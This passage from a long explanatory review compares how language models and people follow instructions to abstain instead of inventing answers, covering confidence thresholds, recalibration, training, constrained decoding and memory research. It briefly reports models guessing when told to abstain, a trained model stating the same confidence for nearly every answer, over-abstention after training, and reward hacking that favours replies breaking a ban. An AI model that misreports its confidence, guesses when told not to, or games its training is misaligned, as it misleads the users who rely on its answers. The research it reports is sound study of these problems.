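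Moon measured how much more likely the models were to answer at the 50% threshold than at the 90% threshold when the stated chance was between the two. Moon then subtracted the same difference for stated chances outside that range, where changing the threshold should have no effect. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

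This score heavily penalizes models that respond gradually, so Moon also estimated the stated chance at which each model switched from abstaining to answering. For the released OLMo 3, this switching point rose from 55% to only 68% as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. For Tulu 3, it fell from about 11% to 5%.

When the prompt described the same choice without a real question or answer, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. These models could therefore make the comparison to some extent, but much less so when the prompt included their own answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 seem to have relied partly on their own judgement of the answer, which affected their choices about as much as the probability Moon supplied.

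Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better with a real question, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But in the table, raising the threshold barely changed how often they abstained when they had to estimate the probability themselves. Following the instruction takes more than comparing two numbers in a prompt, because the model must also produce one of those numbers and use it.

### Which questions a model declines

Some models mostly decline questions they can't answer, even without a stated threshold. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini no scoring rule, it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions and answered 16% correctly. When they told it never to abstain, it declined 1.5% and answered 22% correctly. About 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave when free to decline.

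GPT-4o was much worse at choosing which questions to answer in an earlier stage of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. They let it abstain but gave it no confidence threshold, and falsely warned it that some questions might have no correct option. It declined 57% of the questions but got only 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question.

GPT-4o could have done better with the information it had. When the researchers calculated its confidence from its probabilities, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 90% of the time.

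A high abstention rate can make a model look cautious even when all the answers it gives are wrong. On 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, the released OLMo 3 abstained on 88% under the 75% rule, and every one of its 24 answers was wrong. The questions were very hard for this model, which got only 6% right without a rule.

When Moon added the line that names "I abstain", the models still ignored the threshold, but they got better at choosing which of the easier main questions to answer. On average, the 12 checkpoints answered only 7% to 9% of these questions and got 81% to 84% of those answers right, compared with about 47% for a random selection of questions.

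Moon compared these choices with a self-assessment signal called P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Selecting the same number of answers by P(True) gave no clear improvement over the models' own choices. Without the additional line, selecting by P(True) worked better on average, but this result varied between checkpoints and depended on how Moon graded the replies.

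### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply the threshold, software can do it instead. In Moon's version, the model has to answer every question, and the software releases an answer only if its probability of being correct, estimated from P(True), is above t. The raw P(True) is not a reliable probability, so the software first recalibrates it using questions with known answers. For example, if answers with a P(True) of 0.9 are right 60% of the time on those questions, the software treats 0.9 as 60%.

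This guarantees that the share of questions answered never rises as the threshold rises. The table compares the method with the additional line on the same 500 questions, with results averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Questions answered, with line | Answers right, with line | Questions answered, external threshold | Answers right, external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
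| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a threshold of 50%, the external method scored clearly higher for all 12 checkpoints. Its answers were less accurate, but it gave far more of them, and 71% accuracy is good enough at that threshold. At 75%, Moon could not tell which method was better. At 90%, the external method scored slightly higher, but regrading about three replies per checkpoint would have erased the difference.

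These results depend on recalibrating with questions like those in the test. Moon also recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, which covers different topics and has many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the method answered 29% of the questions and did worse than always abstaining. The same P(True) corresponded to a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA, so the software released too many wrong answers.

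In the other direction, from PopQA to TriviaQA, the method was too cautious but still beat the additional line at a threshold of 50%. Recalibration moves the cutoff without changing how the answers rank, and a cutoff that suits one set of questions can be badly wrong for another.

Without recalibration, a 75% threshold on P(True) scored well below always abstaining, as did the same threshold on unadjusted stated confidence in Wang and colleagues' test on HLE. To recalibrate, a developer needs questions with known answers that resemble what users will ask. The method also requires an extra query to the model for each answer. For the released OLMo 3, about 200 questions were enough to beat always abstaining at 75%, while 100 were not.

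### Training a model to follow the number

Moon also tried to train the released OLMo 3 to apply the threshold itself, using examples from 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Given a rule with a threshold of 50% or 90%, the model learned to answer only when its recalibrated P(True) was above that threshold.

After training, the model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 50% and none at 90%. At 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training, it should have answered more than at 50%, but it answered only 17%. One likely reason is that only 3.3% of the training examples at the 90% threshold called for an answer. The model could have learned to abstain almost every time it saw that threshold, without learning what the number meant.

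A post-hoc attempt with four thresholds in training (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 54% at 40%, 27% at 50%, 19% at 60% and 5% at 75%. The share fell as the threshold rose, as it should, even at the three thresholds not used in training (40%, 60% and 75%), and inconsistent decisions nearly disappeared. The model also scored higher than always abstaining would at 40% and 60%, but not at 75%.

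Even so, the model failed a test that Moon had set in advance. The test required the model's decisions at each unseen threshold to agree more closely with the external method's decisions at that threshold than at neighbouring ones, and they never did. That is demanding, since a model could follow thresholds in its own way without copying the external method. The improvement is also uncertain, because it comes from a single training run with 50% more examples.

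Both trained versions depended so heavily on wording that a request for a short reply cancelled what they had learned about abstaining. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the first version answered about 1% of questions, but it answered 93% to 94% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. The second version also answered 93% with this line.

Moon tried training the model's stated confidence instead, hoping that software could then compare it with the threshold. In two of three runs, OLMo 3 learned to state 29% for nearly every answer, which is useless for telling good answers from bad.

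The same methods worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, though Moon tried each only once. Always abstaining scores 0. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, training the model's decisions raised its score from −0.05 to +0.09. Training its stated confidence and applying the threshold outside the model gave +0.07. The failures with OLMo 3 therefore do not show that training can't work.

Training a model for one fixed threshold may be easier than training it for any threshold a user might choose. Moon cites a study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a model trained to adjust to the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Models trained for one penalty each did better, and at high penalties they beat an external threshold.

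## How people fare when told to stop making things up

People receive similar instructions in exams, police interviews and courtrooms, and psychologists have measured how well they follow them. This depends largely on whether they can tell a guess from a memory. A student who guesses a date in an exam usually knows it is a guess, but a patient with brain damage may believe their own account of a day at the office that never happened.

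### Deciding whether to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, divide the decision to answer into three steps. A person first retrieves the best answer that comes to mind. Monitoring then produces an estimate, Pₐ, of the probability that this answer is correct. Finally, control compares the estimate with a criterion, Pᵣ꜀, and the person answers if

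Pₐ ≥ Pᵣ꜀

This is almost the same rule as a confidence threshold for a model, except that people usually have to set it themselves, based on what is at stake. Their estimates also have to differ from answer to answer. Someone who gave every answer a 50% chance and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated but have no way to choose which answers to withhold.

Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. About half had to recall the answers, and the others chose from five options. In the first round, the students had to answer every question and rate their confidence. In the second, they could skip questions. One group won 1 shekel for each right answer and lost 1 for each wrong one, so answering paid off only when a student was more than 50% confident. The other group lost 10 shekels for each wrong answer,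 which raised the break-even point to 91%.

| | Had to answer | Could skip, penalty 1 | Could skip, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: right, of all questions | 47% | 38% | 39% |
| Recall: right, of answers given | 47% | 76% | 88% |
| Five options: right, of all questions | 64% | 47% | 44% |
| Five options: right, of answers given | 64% | 84% | 91% |

In the recall test with the small penalty, wrong answers fell from 53% of the questions to about 12%, while right answers fell by only 9 percentage points. The higher penalty seems not to have lowered right answers any further in the recall test, but the group given it happened to know more already. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the higher penalty lowered right answers by another 5.5 points, averaged over both tests.

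They also estimated each student's criterion, which in the recall test averaged 50% with the small penalty and 80% with the large one. A single criterion per student accounted for about 92% of all decisions to answer or skip. The money made the students more selective but did not help them remember more, since only about 1% of the answers changed between the two rounds.

Students did much worse when their confidence misled them. In a second experiment, 30 students answered ordinary questions mixed with "deceptive" ones, which many people confidently get wrong in the same way. For example, many people say that the capital of Australia is Sydney instead of Canberra. When the students could skip questions, at a penalty of 1, the share of their answers that were right rose from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones.

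The ordinary questions were easier, so Koriat and Goldsmith also put together a set as hard as the deceptive one. On that set, the share rose from 11% to 63%, so the difference came from monitoring, not from how much the students knew. The students' criteria for answering were about the same for both kinds of question, so they were trying equally hard to avoid errors, but on the deceptive questions they couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

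### Permission to say "I don't know"

Children and adults often answer unanswerable questions if they sound plausible. Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in which Scoboria and Fisico reduced this by explicitly encouraging interviewees to say "don't know". Lifehacker summarises what appears to be the same experiment, with 78 students. Students who were encouraged this way gave fewer wrong answers than the others and as many right ones.

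A witness who says "don't know" may never have seen the detail, may have forgotten it, or may have an answer in mind but doubt it. Fisico (2009), in *The effects of interviewer instructions and interviewee motivation*, either encouraged or discouraged "don't know" replies and had interviewers follow up on them. The follow-up turned a significant share of these replies into answers that Fisico could mark as right or wrong. This raised accuracy on unanswerable questions but lowered it on answerable ones, presumably because some of the withheld answers were wrong.

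Exams often discourage guessing with both an instruction and a penalty, and the two can conflict. On a multiple-choice test with k options, a common rule gives 1 point for a right answer and takes away 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one. A random guess then scores, on average,

1/k − [(k − 1)/k] × [1/(k − 1)] = 0

On a five-option question, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, so guessing breaks even at 20% confidence, the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of being right and gains 0.0625 points on average by guessing. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) point out in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that under such rules a student who wants the highest expected score never does better by skipping. Students who obey the instruction not to guess can therefore score lower.

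Their solution was to count only right answers, so that nobody has a reason to skip a question. Kalai and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for models. Both positions make sense because the tests have different purposes. An examiner wants to compare what students know, and some students' greater willingness to guess distorts that comparison. A developer also needs to know how often a model guesses, because people will rely on its answers.

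People who know equally much differ in how willing they are to guess. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, an experiment with practice questions from a history exam, every participant answered every question when errors carried no penalty. With a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew as much and were just as confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. Participants who skipped questions scored worse than others with the same knowledge. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, found a similar gap in about 10,000 maths tests, on the half of the questions where blank answers earned points.

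The framing of a scoring rule also affects how sure people think they need to be before answering, as three experiments in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* showed. People may therefore respond differently to Kalai and colleagues' two scoring rules, even though the same decisions are best under both.

### Warnings about false memories

A person with a false memory isn't aware of guessing. Psychologists can create these memories with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task, in which people study a list of related words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". The word that links them, "sleep", is not on the list, but many people later remember seeing or hearing it.

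Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) combined the results of 108 such studies. On average, people recalled the missing word 34% of the time and a word on the list 50% of the time. Yet 89% of the words they reported were correct, because a list typically has about 15 words and only one missing word. People easily confuse these recall rates with the share of reported words that are correct. Of 38 psychology students who had just read and discussed a review of this research, 84% thought a recalled word was about as likely to be the missing word as one from the list. A reader makes a similar mistake by treating a model's hallucination rate as the share of its answers that are wrong.

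A general request for caution does little against this illusion. Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997), in *Remembering words not presented in lists*, told one group nothing about it, urged a second to avoid all false recognitions, and explained the illusion to a third. The third group falsely recognised words missing from the lists less often than either of the others, but still did so frequently. The second group's instruction most resembles "do not hallucinate", while the explanation given to the third is more like AbstentionBench's detailed system prompt.

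In *Attempting to avoid illusory memories*, McDermott and Roediger (1998) made the task about as easy as they could. They included the linking word in half of the lists, warned people about the illusion of remembering it when it was absent, and asked about a single word immediately after each list. The warning weakened the illusion, but people were still poor at telling whether the linking word had been in the list.

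In *Working memory differences in illusory recollection of critical lures*, Bixter and Daniel (2013) report that students who received a warning recognised 78% of the words they had studied and falsely recognised 68% of the related words they had not. For students without a warning, the figures were 80% and 85% respectively. The warned students accepted nearly as many of the studied words, so the warning seems to have improved their judgement and not just made them more reluctant to say "yes". However, the figures come from two separate experiments with 39 students each, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

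Following the warning also takes mental effort. Among students who received it, those with a larger working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while doing something else) tended to have fewer false recognitions (a correlation of −0.49). Without the warning, the correlation was −0.14 and not significant. Bixter and Daniel think that people who know about the illusion try to identify the missing word while studying the list, then remember to reject it. In support of this idea, Neuschatz, Benoit and Payne (2003) found in *Effective Warnings in the Deese-Roediger-McDermott False-Memory Paradigm* that warnings helped only with lists whose missing word was easy to identify.

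If this explanation is right, a warning should help less when it comes after the list. That could be why Koriat and colleagues call the effect of warnings on false memories negligible, while Bixter and Daniel conclude that a warning before the list usually reduces them. A model always receives "do not hallucinate" after its training, when the instruction can no longer change what the model has stored.

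Koriat and colleagues use the model of monitoring and control to explain why the illusion persists. The missing word comes to mind with high confidence, so it meets even a strict criterion. In *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm*, Miller, Guerin and Wolford (2011) disagree in part, arguing that the illusion also reflects how people choose their criterion.

### Inventions that become memories

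People can also come to believe answers they knowingly invented. Zaragoza and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, showed adults a video of an event and then made them answer questions about things they had not seen. The interviewer told them some of their invented answers were correct and responded neutrally to the rest. A week later, the participants had false memories of events they had knowingly made up, especially those the interviewer had confirmed.

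Telling the witnesses not to invent anything would therefore have helped most at the first interview, when they could still tell what they were making up. A week later, they could repeat what they had invented even while trying to report only what they remembered.

### Confabulation after brain injury

Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) define confabulation as the emergence of memories of events that never happened. Hirstein acknowledges in *What is confabulation?* that the definition is controversial, but researchers mostly agree that patients who confabulate believe what they say. Hirstein gives the example of a retired office worker who, when asked about yesterday, describes doing the year-end inventory.

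Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which patients produce in response to questions or memory tests, from spontaneous ones, which arise without prompting and which patients may act on. Nahum and colleagues studied four forms in 29 patients with amnesia. Researchers still debate whether the forms have different causes.

Poor memory alone does not make someone confabulate. Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed* describes a study in which Schnider and Ptak compared six patients who acted on invented stories with 12 who had comparable amnesia but did not. The six seemed unable to suppress memories irrelevant to the present situation. If so, they were recalling too much at the wrong time, not just filling gaps. According to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*, frontal lobe damage, once a popular explanation, may be neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation.

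Many patients also don't know that anything is wrong with their memory. McGlynn and Schacter (1989) report that some patients with amnesia claim to have a perfectly normal memory. Such a patient has no obvious reason to say "I don't know", even when told that they may.

Correcting patients often fails too. Schnider (2003) writes that patients may be surprised by evidence against their beliefs and look for explanations, but do not change their minds. One patient in Berne, convinced of being in Bordeaux, admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

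This shows resistance to correction, which is different from failing to obey an instruction given in advance. To test obedience directly, researchers could ask patients the same questions with and without the instruction "say 'I don't know' unless you are sure", then count right answers, false memories and abstentions. The instruction would be more likely to help with provoked confabulations, because the patient might have some doubt about the answer. Someone who already believes a false memory and is acting on it would see no reason to apply the instruction.

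### How models compare

Confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones about equally well in people and models. Koriat and Goldsmith's results imply that, leaving out ties, students gave a right answer a higher confidence rating than one of their own wrong answers about 93% of the time in the recall test and 84% in the test with five options. The figure for GPT-4o was about 90% in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with four options. On the deceptive questions, the students' figure was only 63%.

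The students and GPT-4o differed more in how they used their confidence. The students' confidence predicted whether they would answer a question even better than it predicted whether they were right, while GPT-4o applied its confidence thresholds much less sharply. Rating each answer first may have helped the students decide consistently, but half of the students in the second experiment chose which questions to skip before giving any ratings, and the overall pattern was the same.

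People also responded more strongly to penalties than most models do. In the recall test, the ideal criterion rose by 41 percentage points between the two penalties, and the students' average criterion rose by 30. The students had to work out the stakes for themselves. The models in Wang and colleagues' test had to do the same, but penalties hardly changed how often they abstained.

The students still didn't follow the rule perfectly. At a penalty of 10, 88% of their answers in the recall test were right, slightly below the 91% they needed to break even. By a rough calculation, they scored about −0.1 points per question, while the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested at a penalty of 9 scored between −1.0 and −1.5. The questions were different, so the gap is only suggestive. The students also had a reason to take more risks than the rule implied, because Koriat and Goldsmith had promised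 that nobody would have to pay any losses.

When errors carry no penalty, people guess as freely as models do. Everyone in the history experiment answered every question, and Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions. But a student can change strategy as soon as the examiner announces a penalty, whereas a model's tendency to guess comes largely from its training, and describing a penalty in a prompt doesn't change the model's actual rewards or losses.

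It is harder to compare how long an instruction lasts in people and in models, because the experiments on people were too short to test whether they would still be careful after hours of questioning. Models often follow rules less well over a long conversation, or lose them when software shortens the text. An invention can last longer in a person, however. Zaragoza and colleagues' witnesses kept theirs for at least a week, while a model that builds on its own false claim normally starts afresh in the next conversation, unless its developer trains it on such output, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

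The distinction between knowing and unknowing invention applies only loosely to models. The s1.1 model expressed doubt in its reasoning about the ladder problem but answered anyway, much like a student knowingly guessing. In such cases, an instruction could lead the model to act on its doubt. The high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found are more like the students' answers about Australia or false memories of "sleep", because nothing about the answer seems doubtful. But signs of doubt in a model's activity or written reasoning aren't evidence that the model is aware of inventing something, as a witness is.

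To withhold an answer, people only have to control what they say, which is easier than trying not to think of a white bear. They also have the advantage of being able to stay silent, whereas a model has to produce some text, and its training may have made an answer more likely than an abstention.

Unlike a person, a model can answer a question again without any memory of its first answer, so a developer can check whether the two answers agree. That check would have been nearly useless on Koriat and Goldsmith's students, who almost always repeated their first answer.

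### Is "confabulation" a better word?

Some researchers prefer to say that language models confabulate rather than hallucinate. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023), Smith, Greaves and Panch argued that hallucination is a disorder of perception and that language models don't perceive anything. "Confabulation" better describes fluent false statements produced without intent to deceive.

Farquhar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) use "confabulation" more narrowly, for false answers that change arbitrarily when a model answers the same question again. Their definition includes the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave, but not an error that a model repeats every time. The clinical meaning also covers false beliefs that stay the same, such as the one the patient in Berne held on to despite the evidence.

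In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation" as terms for a model's false statements. They argue that both words suggest something unusual happens when a model writes a falsehood, although it produces true and false statements by the same process of predicting text. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for the truth.

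Their objection is a useful warning against treating a model as a patient with a damaged memory, because a model can produce falsehoods while working exactly as its training made it work. But a model that produces true and false statements by the same general process can still contain some information about which ones are likely to be false, as Ferrando and colleagues' work on familiar names suggests.

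## Ways of making a prohibition hold

A developer who wants a language model to obey a prohibition can reword the instruction, block words while the model generates them, retrain the model, check its output, or limit what it can do. The most reliable of these methods work only for prohibitions that software can check.

### Wording

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do. In its example, "Do not use markdown in your response" (markdown is a notation for headings, lists and bold type) becomes a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". Anthropic also recommends giving a reason. Instead of just writing "NEVER use ellipses", a developer can explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Claude can generalise from the explanation, so it might avoid other unpronounceable symbols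 too.

Even so, a longer sample prompt on the same page describes the desired prose and then adds "DO NOT use ordered lists", with two exceptions. Anthropic warns that this prompt can remove useful structure from answers from Claude Fable 5.1, which already uses less formatting than earlier models. A ban that corrects one model's habit can therefore make a later model's answers worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words such as "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules. For judgement calls, such as whether to search again, it recommends describing how to decide. But according to TechFeed, OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 Astra also lists overused phrases to forbid, including "delve into" and "it's worth noting". A positive instruction could hardly replace that list, because almost any other phrase would be acceptable.

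Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends putting negative constraints at the end of a complex request, because the model may drop them if they come too early. This fits the earlier finding that models followed more formatting rules when the rules were repeated at the end of the input. For very long conversations, Anthropic suggests inserting reminders into the user's messages or restoring them during compaction. Such a reminder might have preserved Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw.

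Google also warns that a broad "do not guess" or "do not infer" can make Gemini 3 fail at basic logic or arithmetic. Its example is "What was the profit? Do not infer." A model could take this to rule out subtracting costs from revenue. Google suggests instead telling the model to calculate and reason from the supplied text without adding outside information. But a later sample prompt in the same guide includes "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts".

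All three companies also recommend or show ways for a model to avoid inventing an answer. In one of Google's examples, the model first checks whether it can open a web page and, if it can't, writes "No Info" and stops. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* bans fabricating exact figures and offers alternatives such as asking a clarifying question or labelling assumptions. The GPT-5.5 guide suggests placeholders for drafts with little evidence behind them. With a placeholder, Apple's mail feature could write "I'll bring the contract on [day]" instead of inventing a day. Anthropic suggests having Claude quote the relevant parts of a long document before answering.

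These companies know their models well, but they offer this advice without compliance rates. Independent tests of the same ideas are scarce.

### A ban compared with a positive target

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, compared a ban with a positive alternative. Developers often have questions with good answers but no reasoning to connect them. They can show a model both, have it write the reasoning, and train other models on the result. But the reasoning may rely on the answer, which those other models won't be able to see. An obvious precaution is to add the instruction "do not reveal the answer until the end".

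Peng and colleagues tested this instruction, a more threatening version of it, and a neutral prompt. As an alternative, they had the model write an outline first. Each step in the outline has a label, such as planning or inference, and a description, such as "calculate the ratio", that omits the number itself. The model then expands the outline into full reasoning, with the answer visible to it throughout.

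Their measure of how much the answer steers the writing is

A = (1/T) × Σ [H(next token | question, reasoning so far) − H(next token | question, answer, reasoning so far)]

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and H is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. A is high if seeing the answer makes each token much easier to predict. The table gives A and two other measures for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The scores are rescaled so that reasoning written without seeing the answer is at the low end and the answer itself is at the high end.

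| Prompt | Answer's words in the reasoning | Steering by the answer (A) | How far the reasoning gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| "Do not reveal the answer" | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger ban | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The ban removed a few of the answer's words from the reasoning but increased the answer's influence on it. Peng and colleagues attribute this to an ironic process, in which the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. The neutral prompt also contains the answer, so merely mentioning it cannot explain the increase, which is an advantage over most of the white bear experiments on models. But A is also high for reasoning that carefully avoids stating the answer, because knowing the answer makes such text easier to predict, so the result doesn't show that the model was monitoring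 itself.

The comparison also tests more than positive wording, because the outline method adds a planning step and a restriction that the outline should not contain specific values. A one-step positive instruction would make the comparison fairer.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning written by a larger model, the ban again did worse than the outline. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, the trained model scored 38.2 with neutral reasoning, 35.5 with the ban and 39.4 with outlines. On competition mathematics, training on any of the three lowered the model's score, from 70.0 to 33.3, 35.0 and 40.0 respectively.

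### Blocking words during generation

Software can enforce a word ban without relying on the model's obedience. The model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Token masking, a form of constrained decoding, sets the scores of forbidden tokens to −∞, which makes their probabilities zero. The remaining probabilities rise in proportion:

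P′(i) = P(i) / (1 − P_B)

P_B is the total probability of the forbidden tokens. Suppose a model has written "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 4%. If only "Paris" is forbidden, P_B is 90%. Masking "Paris" enforces the ban perfectly, but rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 100% raises "Lyon", a false answer, from 4% to 40%.

With backtracking, the software waits until the model has completed a word, then compares it with the forbidden list. If the word is forbidden, the software returns to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position and lets the model continue. This avoids blocking harmless words in advance, but the model has to generate some text twice.

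Candussio and colleagues compared both methods with an ordinary prompt on 194 Italian Taboo cards, with a limit of 30 words per clue. The masking was broad, because it blocked any token that could begin a word related to a forbidden one. One card forbids the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the common words "per" (for) and "la" (the). For that card, the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including the start of "larghezza" (width). On average, it blocked 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000.

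They also tried feature steering on Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal pattern most strongly associated with each forbidden word, then pushed the model's activations away from those patterns as it wrote. The prompt for this method did not contain the forbidden words.

The first three columns of figures show the percentage of clues that obeyed the rules. The last column shows how often Gemma, acting as the guesser, ranked the start of the target word among its ten most likely tokens after reading one of its own clues.

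| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | Gemma's clues that Gemma could guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 | 24.7 |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 | 11.3 |
| Masking | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 | 17.5 |
| Backtracking | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 | 17.0 |
| Feature steering | 55.7 | – | – | 21.1 |

Gemma scored 98.5% with masking and 91.2% when the prompt listed the forbidden words. With masking, it never used a forbidden word, and its few failures were clues that contained the target word, which neither the prompt nor the mask had banned. This problem was more common in gpt-oss-20b. Without reasoning, that model leaked the target in 3.1% of clues with the prompt and 17.5% with masking, probably because the target became a likelier choice once the other obvious words were unavailable. Leaks also largely explain why gpt-oss-20b with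 reasoning did worse with masking than with the prompt.

Reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with the prompt by 25 percentage points. Time to think seems to help people too. When eight volunteers wrote clues, 97.5% of their deliberate clues avoided the forbidden words and related words, compared with 82.1% of their spontaneous ones.

Backtracking should have made violations impossible, but about 1% of the reasoning model's clues still contained a forbidden word. Methods of this kind guarantee compliance only if the software that enforces the prohibition works correctly.

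The restrictions made Gemma's clues less informative to Gemma, and the prompt had the largest effect. People also had the most trouble with clues from prompted models, guessing the target from 23.4% of them (15 of 64), compared with 38.1% (24 of 63) under constrained decoding and 31.0% (9 of 29) under steering. The samples are small, so this ranking is uncertain, and leaked target words may have made some of the constrained clues easier. By comparison, people guessed the target from 85% of the clues that other people had written deliberately.

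Some clues were useless even when they obeyed the rules. For "semolino" (semolina), the steered model described a small bump on the skin, and a constrained version described a drop of salty liquid. About 45% of the steered clues switched to another language, compared with 6% under constrained decoding and none with the prompt. Steering was much less reliable here than asking in the prompt, although it might seem well suited to topic bans because it acts on ideas instead of spellings.

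Constrained decoding suits bans on words, characters and formats. Anthropic's structured outputs, for example, force an answer into a format the developer specifies, which would satisfy Apple's demand for valid JSON. Constrained decoding can't enforce "do not hallucinate", because whether a token such as "1947" is right depends on the sentence it appears in.

### Training a model to avoid a named topic

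Developers can also train a model to obey prohibitions that a list of tokens can't express. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) did this in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* for what they called the Pink Elephant Problem, in which a system prompt forbids one subject (the "pink elephant") and names a related one to discuss instead (the "grey elephant"). In their example, a chatbot for British students must not discuss American universities, but a student asks about Stanford.

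Researchers used language models to write 162,000 conversations about pairs such as Nike and Adidas, in which one of the two was forbidden and the chatbot mentioned it in the last reply. A model then criticised that reply and rewrote it without the mention. This produced a contrastive pair, meaning two replies to the same conversation that differ mainly in whether they obey the ban.

Direct Principle Feedback feeds these pairs into a standard training method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

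loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here x is the conversation, including the ban, y⁺ is the reply rewritten to keep the ban, and y⁻ is the original reply, which breaks it. π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ is the function from Rana's formula. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻, so training favours replies that keep the ban, whereas in reward hacking it can reward replies that break a ban in the prompt.

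The test used pairs of subjects that had not appeared in training. GPT-4 judged whether each reply mentioned the forbidden subject, directly or indirectly. Its judgments matched one human judge's on 94.5% of a sample and another's on 98.5%.

| Model | Mentions the subject, no ban | Mentions the subject, with ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
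| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

When there was no ban, the trained models mentioned the subjects as often as before training, so they had learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid the subjects altogether. Their general ability changed little. The 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on a conversation test and slightly higher on knowledge and reasoning tests.

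Before training, the ban had no effect on the larger OpenHermes model, even though the prompt also named a subject to discuss instead. Naming an alternative therefore doesn't help a model that hasn't learned to act on such instructions. Castricato and colleagues write that mentioning a topic makes a model more likely to bring it up. Their results provide little support for this, since the rate rose by 3 points in one model and didn't rise in the other.

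After training, the ban still failed about one time in seven, partly because some users in the test asked about the forbidden subject directly. These models are now old, but the result shows that training can make even indirect mentions, which no list of words would catch, less likely, though it can't rule them out.

### Training a model to admit ignorance

Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it say so too often. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to recognise when a supplied text did not contain the answer to a question. Its accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 58% to 84%, but on answerable ones it fell from 79% to 52%. Further training on ordinary questions restored most of the lost accuracy on answerable questions but reduced accuracy on unanswerable ones to 21%.

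Li and colleagues avoided this trade-off with a different second stage. They trained the model on questions that came with additional instructions, such as a word limit, and had it check whether it had followed them all. Accuracy then reached 80% on answerable questions and 93% on unanswerable ones. The loss of correct answers was therefore avoidable, at least when the model could look for the evidence in its prompt.

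#### Invented terms

For questions without a supplied text, a developer first needs examples of things the model can't know. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, made them by inventing terms, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". They checked three search engines and a large collection of training text to make sure the terms did not exist. Their training set, HypoTermInstruct, contains questions that combine an invented term with a real one. A good answer explains the real term and states that the invented one is unknown.

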